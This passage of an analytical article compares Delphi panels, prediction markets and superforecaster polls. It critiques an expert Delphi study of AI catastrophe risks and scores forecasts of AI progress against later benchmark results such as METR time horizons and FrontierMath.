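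The percentages are means, whereas most Delphi studies report medians. A few high answers can raise a mean a great deal. If eight panelists out of ten gave a 5% chance of catastrophe and two gave 85%, the mean would be 21% and the median 5%. High answers could have raised the means here, because Saeri and colleagues found that panelists disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe. The 95% intervals show roughly how much the mean might vary with a different sample of similar panelists, but not how far it might be from the truth.

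The comparison between the two scenarios is also hard to interpret. The researchers described the mitigations in one sentence to avoid anchoring panelists on particular policies, and they acknowledge that panelists may have imagined quite different ones. The fall from 21.5% to 12% therefore doesn't measure the effect of any specific policy.

A separate question let every panelist choose up to three top concerns from all 24 risks. Only 27% chose the top-ranked risk, weapons and cyberattacks. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth on this question but twentieth by severity. Part of the difference may be due to who answered. Only panelists who claimed expertise in a risk rated its severity, and the researchers think such people may be especially worried about it.

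### A million deaths or $100 billion

The 21.5% figure is based on the panel's broad definition of catastrophe, which covered ten kinds of harm. The top level of harm began at a million deaths, $100 billion in financial losses, or an outcome such as global democratic collapse, so the figure is not the chance that AI will kill more than a million people.

Equating a million deaths with a $100 billion loss values each death at $100,000. US government departments usually value the prevention of one death at more than $10 million when they assess regulations. At $10 million per death, a $100 billion loss is equivalent to 10,000 deaths.

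The financial level is also internally inconsistent. The scale describes it as "economic collapse", but $100 billion is only about 0.1% of the world's annual output. A panelist who followed the words would give a much lower probability than one who followed the number. The scale's example of an infrastructure catastrophe is several countries without power. Read literally, that would include the April 2025 blackout, which cut power across most of Spain and Portugal for hours.

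The scale doesn't make clear how to count harm that builds up over time. One panelist wrote that it would be very hard to keep the cost of discrimination by AI below $20 billion a year. Over five years that comes to $100 billion, enough to count as a catastrophe, even if the cost in any single year is far below that level. Another panelist asked whether to count all the harm or only the difference from a world without AI.

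The researchers recognise several of these problems. They raised the financial threshold from $10 billion to $100 billion after a pilot test, because some risks already cost more than $10 billion a year. The level below still ended at $10 billion, so a loss of $50 billion fits no level. They also say that authoritarian lock-in might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. They wanted one scale for very different harms, which requires some awkward equivalences, but these make it impossible to tell how much of the 21.5% refers to mass death and how much to large financial losses.

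Average severity has a further problem, because it treats the five levels as equally spaced. In terms of deaths, level 3 means between one and 99, level 4 means up to a million, and level 5 means more than a million. A risk that is certain to reach level 3 has an average severity of 3. So does a risk with an even chance of level 1 or level 5, since

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 5 = 3.

The first risk would kill at most 99 people, while the second has an expected death toll of at least half a million. The chance of catastrophe is therefore a better guide to priorities than average severity, despite the faults in its definition. The choice of measure matters for false information, which has almost the same average severity as dangerous capabilities but a much lower chance of catastrophe.

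### Why the risks cannot be added together

If 18 risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be

1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 85%.

Saeri and colleagues did not ask the panel for the joint probability, and they warn readers not to infer a high one from the separate figures.

The 24 risks are far from independent, and some overlap by definition. An AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon could count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. Competitive dynamics and governance failure are more causes of harm than kinds of harm. If a race led a company to release an unsafe system that then enabled a deadly attack, panelists could count the same deaths under all four of these headings.

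Without information about the overlap, the separate figures give only a wide range for the chance of at least one catastrophe. That chance can't be lower than the chance of the most likely catastrophe, so if a single forecaster had given all these figures, it would have to be between 21.5% and 100%. The organisers could have narrowed the range by also asking how likely AI is to cause any catastrophe by 2030.

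The figures lose some of these qualifications when people repeat them. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the public summary of the study, states in a heading that 18 of the 24 risks "carry" at least a 10% probability of catastrophe, though the text below attributes this to the experts' judgment. A footnote in the full report describes the numbers as summaries of belief and the 10% line as a reference level, not an objective threshold. It adds that small changes to the severity scale could move risks across the line. Yet the report's conclusion uses the same line to argue that a 10% risk would be unacceptable under most risk-governance frameworks.

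### Who is vulnerable and who is responsible

The panel agreed more about who should act. Panelists gave most of the responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. They rated AI users and other affected people as the most vulnerable to nearly every risk, and information, finance and national security as the most exposed sectors.

Saeri and colleagues counted a rating as a consensus if at least 90% of answers fell within one point of the median on a five-point scale. They also required a minimum share of answers to match the median exactly, but they give that minimum as 60% in one place and 50% in another. By their count, panelists reached consensus on 81% of the ratings with a median of "extremely vulnerable" but on only 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable".

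Some of the disagreements are about facts, such as who is exposed to a risk, and better evidence could resolve them. Evidence cannot settle others, such as whether a company that supplies computing power should be held responsible for what its customers build. A Delphi panel can report how opinion is divided on questions of this second kind, but its median does not estimate a true value, because there isn't one.

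### Breaking a risk into smaller questions

Some researchers who model the effect of AI on cyber risk collect narrower estimates from experts using the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). Experts first study a question and privately give a best guess and a range. They then see one another's figures without names and discuss the evidence and the question's wording with a facilitator. Afterwards each expert makes a second private estimate, and the organisers average these. The discussion makes experts somewhat less anonymous than in Delphi, but it lets them clear up misunderstandings before they give their final answers.

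A simple model might calculate the expected damage per year as

number of attackers × attacks per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

If experts think that an AI system would increase both the number of attackers and the chance of success by half, the expected damage rises by a factor of 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25. Anyone who disagrees can see which estimate to dispute, which is impossible with a single figure such as 21.5%. But errors also multiply, so if all four estimates are twice the true value, the result is 16 times the true value.

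The method also takes a lot of experts' time. Suppose a model has ten steps and the organisers want estimates for three levels of AI capability. An expert who gives a low, middle and high figure for each step at each level, before and after the discussion, has to produce 180 numbers. The MIT-led team kept its risk categories broad because finer ones would have been too much work for a three-round panel.

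### Panels of language models

Language models could do this work in minutes. Lorenz and Fritz (2026) tested panels of language models in place of human experts, again on cyber risk. They compared the models' estimates with known results and with human panels' answers.

Such a test can reveal a bad panel, but passing it does not show that a panel would be right about quantities nobody has measured. Success on known results raises the same doubt as success on RAND's almanac questions, and the answers, or something close to them, may also have been in a model's training data. Agreement with human experts shows that the models can reproduce expert opinion. If the experts are too worried or too relaxed, models that match them will be wrong in the same way.

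Adding more models may not help much either, because they learn from much of the same text and tend to make the same mistakes. If each model's error has variance σ² and any two models' errors have a correlation of ρ, the error of the average of *n* models has variance

σ² [ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*].

If the models' errors have a correlation of 0.8, the average forecast of a ten-model panel has 82% of the error variance of a single model, and that of a thousand-model panel has about 80%. The formula also applies to human experts, who share sources and assumptions too. But organisers can recruit people with different training and experience, whereas one model given ten different job titles draws on the same evidence each time.

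## Delphi compared with prediction markets and superforecasters

Prediction markets and prediction polls depend on checking forecasts against outcomes, but Delphi organisers seldom do this, and a panelist gains nothing by being right.

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. If a contract pays $1 and last sold for 22 cents, traders read the price as a 22% probability. Anyone who thinks the probability is higher can buy the contract in the hope of a profit, and their buying pushes the price up. Undark (2026) reports that before the 2024 US presidential election, prices on the Polymarket exchange implied a 58% chance that Donald Trump would win.

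In a prediction poll, people state probabilities directly and update them whenever they like. A formula combines the current forecasts into one figure, and the organisers score each forecast once they know the outcome. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

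The psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues ran such polls in a tournament that a US intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. Each year they picked roughly the most accurate 2% of participants, called them superforecasters and grouped them in teams. They measured accuracy mostly on political and economic questions that resolved within months.

| | Delphi | Prediction market | Prediction poll |
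|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Experts whom the organisers choose | Anyone who wants to trade, unless the market is private | Volunteers, or superforecasters |
| What they see of others' views | A summary of anonymous answers, sometimes with reasons | Prices and trades, usually without reasons | Nothing, or teammates' forecasts and reasons |
| Reward for accuracy | Usually none | Profit | Scores and rankings, sometimes prizes |
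| How answers become one figure | Median of the last round | The price at which people trade | Average, often weighted and extremized |
| Must the question resolve? | No | Yes | Yes, for scoring |

### Combining three forecasts

Suppose three people give an event chances of 60%, 70% and 80%. A Delphi organiser would report the median, 70%. A poll organiser might instead convert each probability *p* to log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), and average the results. The log-odds are 0.41, 0.85 and 1.39, and their average, 0.88, converts back to about 71%.

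Many poll organisers then extremize the average, which means moving it away from 50%, because each forecaster may hold evidence that the others lack. Doubling the average log-odds of 0.88, for example, gives 1.76, or about 85%. If all three forecasters had started from even odds and seen entirely separate evidence, it would be correct to add their log-odds, which gives 2.64, or 93%. If they had all seen the same evidence, adding would count it three times. Doubling is a compromise between adding and averaging, and organisers can use past questions to find the multiplier that works best.

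If the event happens, the Brier score is 0.09 for the median and 0.02 for the extremized forecast. If it does not, the scores are 0.49 and 0.73. Extremizing improves the average score only if such events happen more than about 78% of the time, which is halfway between the two forecasts. Delphi panelists who have read one another's reasons also have less separate evidence to combine, so extremizing makes more sense for a panel's first round than for its last.

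### Distant and catastrophic events

Prediction markets handle distant events badly because traders have to tie up their money until the outcome is known. Suppose every trader gives an event an even chance of happening by 2050, and safe investments return 4% a year. A dollar received in 24 years is worth 39 cents today, so a contract that pays a dollar if the event happens is worth about 20 cents, and anyone who reads that price as a probability will underestimate the chance by 30 points. An exchange can correct this by paying interest on deposits. But a trader who then pays 60 cents for a contract worth 70 expects to gain only 17% over 24 years, or about 0.6% a year beyond the interest, so traders have little incentive to correct a ten-point error.

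Catastrophes add another distortion, since nobody can collect a winning bet on human extinction. After a lesser disaster the exchange may be gone, or money may buy little. If traders believe the probability is *p*, and a dollar after the disaster is worth a fraction *s* of a dollar without it, the price should be about

*ps* / (*ps* + 1 − *p*).

If *p* is 20% and *s* is a quarter, the price is about 6 cents. Some people also object to such bets on principle, and Undark mentions a Polymarket contract on a nuclear detonation as one that went too far.

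Polls avoid the problem of collecting winnings, but scoring is a very weak test of forecasts of rare events. Suppose the true chance of a disaster is 3%, and one forecaster says 3% while another says 1%. In 97 cases out of 100 the disaster does not happen, and the less accurate forecaster gets the better score. On average, the accurate forecaster is ahead by only 0.02², or 0.0004, per question. Distinguishing the two with reasonable confidence would take more than a thousand independent questions of this kind.

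Delphi organisers can ask about events that prediction markets cannot settle, as the MIT-led team did with AI catastrophes. This does not make the panel's estimates more accurate, and nobody can check them either.

### Experiments with Delphi and markets

*Methods to Elicit Forecasts from Groups* (Green, Armstrong and Graefe, 2007) lists eight advantages of Delphi over prediction markets. Many people struggle to turn a belief into a price. A Delphi panel needs only 5 to 20 people, too few for most markets, and its members can explain their answers. DARPA, the US defence research agency, also had to cancel a planned market on events such as terrorist attacks one day after announcing it. Most of the eight advantages concern convenience, and Green and colleagues acknowledged that there was not yet evidence on which method was more accurate.

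They argued that speculators can manipulate a market, whereas a Delphi organiser can choose sincere panelists and leave out extreme answers. But this control also lets the organiser steer the result, as the experiments with invented feedback showed.

In *Comparing Face-to-Face Meetings, Nominal Groups, Delphi and Prediction Markets*, Graefe and Armstrong (2011) divided 227 students into 44 groups, 11 for each of the four methods, and gave every group the same ten almanac questions. For example, the groups estimated the percentage of Americans who were 65 or older in 2000, given that it was 4.1% in 1900.

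The Delphi groups answered by computer, saw one another's estimates, ranges and comments, and then answered again. The market groups traded with play money, and the best traders won a few dollars. The nominal groups estimated privately, talked, and estimated privately again. The remaining groups met and agreed on answers.

| Method | Average error, in percentage points | Questions significantly better than meetings | Questions significantly worse |
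|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 5.62 | 2 | 0 |
| Nominal groups | 5.92 | 1 | 1 |
| Prediction markets | 7.07 | 0 | 3 |
| Meetings | 7.21 | – | – |

The four methods did not differ significantly overall, but only Delphi significantly improved on a plain average of its members' earlier estimates. Participants found the markets by far the hardest to use.

Graefe and Armstrong gave markets a difficult test. Most groups had four to six members, and they deliberately chose questions on which nobody was likely to have special knowledge, even though markets are supposed to be good at drawing out scattered knowledge. Graefe's thesis, *Prediction Markets versus Alternative Methods*, also reports a field experiment in which markets did as well as Delphi on long-term forecasting problems. Neither experiment gives a client much reason to prefer either method on accuracy alone.

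### Experiments with polls and markets

The much larger trials of prediction polls did not include Delphi. Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds*, randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to markets or polls and had them forecast 261 geopolitical events over two seasons. Some poll participants worked alone and others worked in teams. The teams had up to 15 members, according to Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets*.

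Market prices were more accurate than the simple average of the poll forecasts. But team polls outperformed the markets when the researchers gave less weight to old forecasts, gave more weight to people with good records, and recalibrated the result. The polls' advantage was largest in the early stages of long questions.

Members of these teams could share reasons, as Delphi panelists can, but they also had scores, rankings and the freedom to update at any time, so their success cannot be credited to Delphi's rounds or anonymity. Delphi organisers can learn more from how the researchers combined the forecasts, since the same poll forecasts lost to the market or beat it depending on the method. A Delphi median gives every panelist equal weight, and organisers who never score their panelists have no record of accuracy to justify weighting them differently.

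Dana and colleagues (2019), in *Are markets more accurate than polls*, used the same people for both methods, which removed one more difference between them. Traders had to state a probability before each trade. When the researchers combined these probabilities using tested formulas, the results were at least as accurate as the market prices, and using the probabilities and prices together was more accurate still. Trading evidently revealed little that a direct question would have missed. *Prediction Without Markets* also found that markets had only a small advantage over alternatives such as polls and statistical models in predicting sports results and film revenues.

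Superforecasters may do better than markets too, though some of the evidence comes from Good Judgment, the company that sells their forecasts. Its *Testing Polymarket's "Most Accurate" Claim* compared superforecasters with Polymarket on central bank decisions. The superforecasters had an average Brier score of 0.135 against Polymarket's 0.159 (lower is better), and were ahead on 76% of days. The comparison covers 1,756 daily forecasts but far fewer meetings, and forecasts for the same meeting on successive days are nearly identical, so they provide much less evidence than 1,756 independent forecasts would.

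### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022 Ezra Karger, Tetlock and colleagues asked 89 superforecasters and 80 experts to forecast threats to humanity. Participants first forecast alone, then exchanged forecasts and arguments in separate teams of superforecasters and experts, and later in mixed teams. They could win prizes for accuracy and for persuasive arguments. Some outcomes would not be known until 2100, so on long-range questions the organisers rewarded participants for predicting what other participants would say. This encourages participants to think carefully about each other's opinions, but it cannot expose an error they all share.

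Like Delphi, the tournament had participants make private estimates first and revise them later, but it also let them argue with one another directly. Their forecasts about AI did not converge. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years, the medians were 12% and about 2%. In a follow-up, 22 people on opposite sides of the question spent about two months examining their disagreement, and the two groups' final estimates were still 20% and 0.12%.

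RAND's panels had moved closer together after seeing little more than a median, but the tournament showed that people with firm views can read opposing numbers and arguments for months without changing their minds. A single median can also mislead when a panel is this divided, because it depends heavily on how many members of each camp the organisers invited.

By 2025 the organisers could score the near-term questions. AI had progressed further than most participants expected on three benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension. It had also reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, an outcome to which experts had given a probability of 8.6% and superforecasters 2.3%. A forecast of 2.3% for an event that happens has a Brier score of 0.95, close to the worst possible. Across the four questions, experts gave the actual outcomes an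 average probability of 24.6% and superforecasters 9.7%.

The two groups were about equally accurate across all the near-term questions, on AI and other subjects. People with better near-term scores did not give consistently higher or lower estimates of existential risk, so the scores could not settle the argument about extinction.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public every month. It mostly asks new questions each time, so it is not a Delphi study. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports on a wave that ran from 20 April to 11 May.

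In that wave, LEAP repeated a question from the previous summer about how much AI would change society by 2040 (on a scale from 1 to 10). Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which narrowed the gap between the groups from 0.36 to 0.17. Nine months of events may have moved the superforecasters towards the experts more than the tournament's arguments did, though this question was also much less contentious than the question of extinction.

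The median expert gave an 80% chance that most LEAP panelists would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Assuming they do, the median forecasts were a 50% chance of that agreement by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The first of these is easy to mistake for an even chance of AGI by 2050 overall. If one person held all these median views, their overall chance would reach 50% in the late 2050s, when the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (0.5/0.8). The panel's own opinion also decides how the question resolves, which invites the objection Sackman made to Martino.

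The LEAP survey's question about software tasks can be checked more reliably. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates how long each of its tasks takes a skilled human and fits a curve to an AI system's success rate as tasks get longer. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 80% time horizon as the task length at which the curve crosses 80% success. The best model's 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median forecasts for the end of 2026 were 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public.

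On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR added a result for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Its 80% horizon was 3 hours and 6 minutes, which already exceeded the public's forecast and was 18 minutes short of the experts' and 24 minutes short of the superforecasters', with more than seven months to go. Judging the forecasts by METR's better-known 50% horizon would make them look much worse than they were. In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, when no model's 80% horizon was close to that.

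The experts' forecast implies a doubling about every seven months from the April baseline, close to the average pace from 2019 to 2025. After the May result, the 80% horizon had to rise only about 10% more to reach 3.4 hours by December. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models were still advancing fast, so the LEAP medians are almost certainly too low.

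### Who was right about recent AI progress

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored a wider set of forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress the most, and AI experts had also underestimated it. Todd found company leaders only a little too optimistic, but his correction was to assume that what they promised in six months would take six to 18 months, up to three times as long.

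Some forecasts were far off. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a major open mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, the Navier–Stokes problem. Todd, a LEAP panelist, forecast in August 2025 that AI would score 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026. His forecast was higher than most of the panel's, but models had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

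Todd's method is biased towards finding underestimates, because in October 2026 he could already show that a forecast for December was too low, but not that one was too high. His own forecast of $225 billion in AI revenue by the end of the year may still prove too high. He also notes that most forecasters were right to expect no large effects on GDP or employment by now. Even so, early scoring cannot explain an error as large as the one on FrontierMath.

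Another group did much better on the same benchmark. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examines a survey in which the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The respondents were 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, and about 13 too low on a test of computer use. The FrontierMath questions may have differed in detail between the two surveys. Neither survey used Delphi feedback or a market, so the method of asking can hardly explain the difference in accuracy, which probably had more to do with who answered and which trend they had in mind.

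Whether benchmarks are the right measure is also disputed. Naam (*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, 2026) cites data on work inside OpenAI and Google and calculates that estimates based on METR's tests overstate the 80% horizon there by factors of 33 and 41. ErnestScribbler (*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, 2026) found that plausible errors in the human completion times could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3 but barely changed the doubling time. LEAP's panelists were forecasting METR's published number, so neither point makes their forecasts more accurate. But people who underestimated the benchmark may have been closer to the truth about how useful AI would be at work.

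An error shared by all the groups is weak evidence against any one method. The groups had read much of the same research and seen the same trend lines, and no way of averaging forecasts of 3, 3.4 and 3.5 hours could have produced 6. The differences between groups are more informative. Superforecasters did worse than experts in the 2022 tournament and in Todd's wider comparison, which suggests that skill at forecasting politics does not carry over fully to AI. That pattern is not constant, however. In LEAP's latest wave, superforecasters expected AI to manage eight-hour tasks with 80% success by 2028, while experts expected this by 2030.

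The methods might still have treated a dissenter differently. Todd had forecast an 80% horizon of 6 hours by the end of 2026. In a market, he could have moved the price by betting heavily on that forecast. In a poll, a good record would have given his forecast extra weight. In a Delphi study, his number would hardly have affected the median, but the other panelists could have read his reasons before answering again. None of the AI forecasts scored so far came from a Delphi study that could show whether his reasons would have changed their answers.
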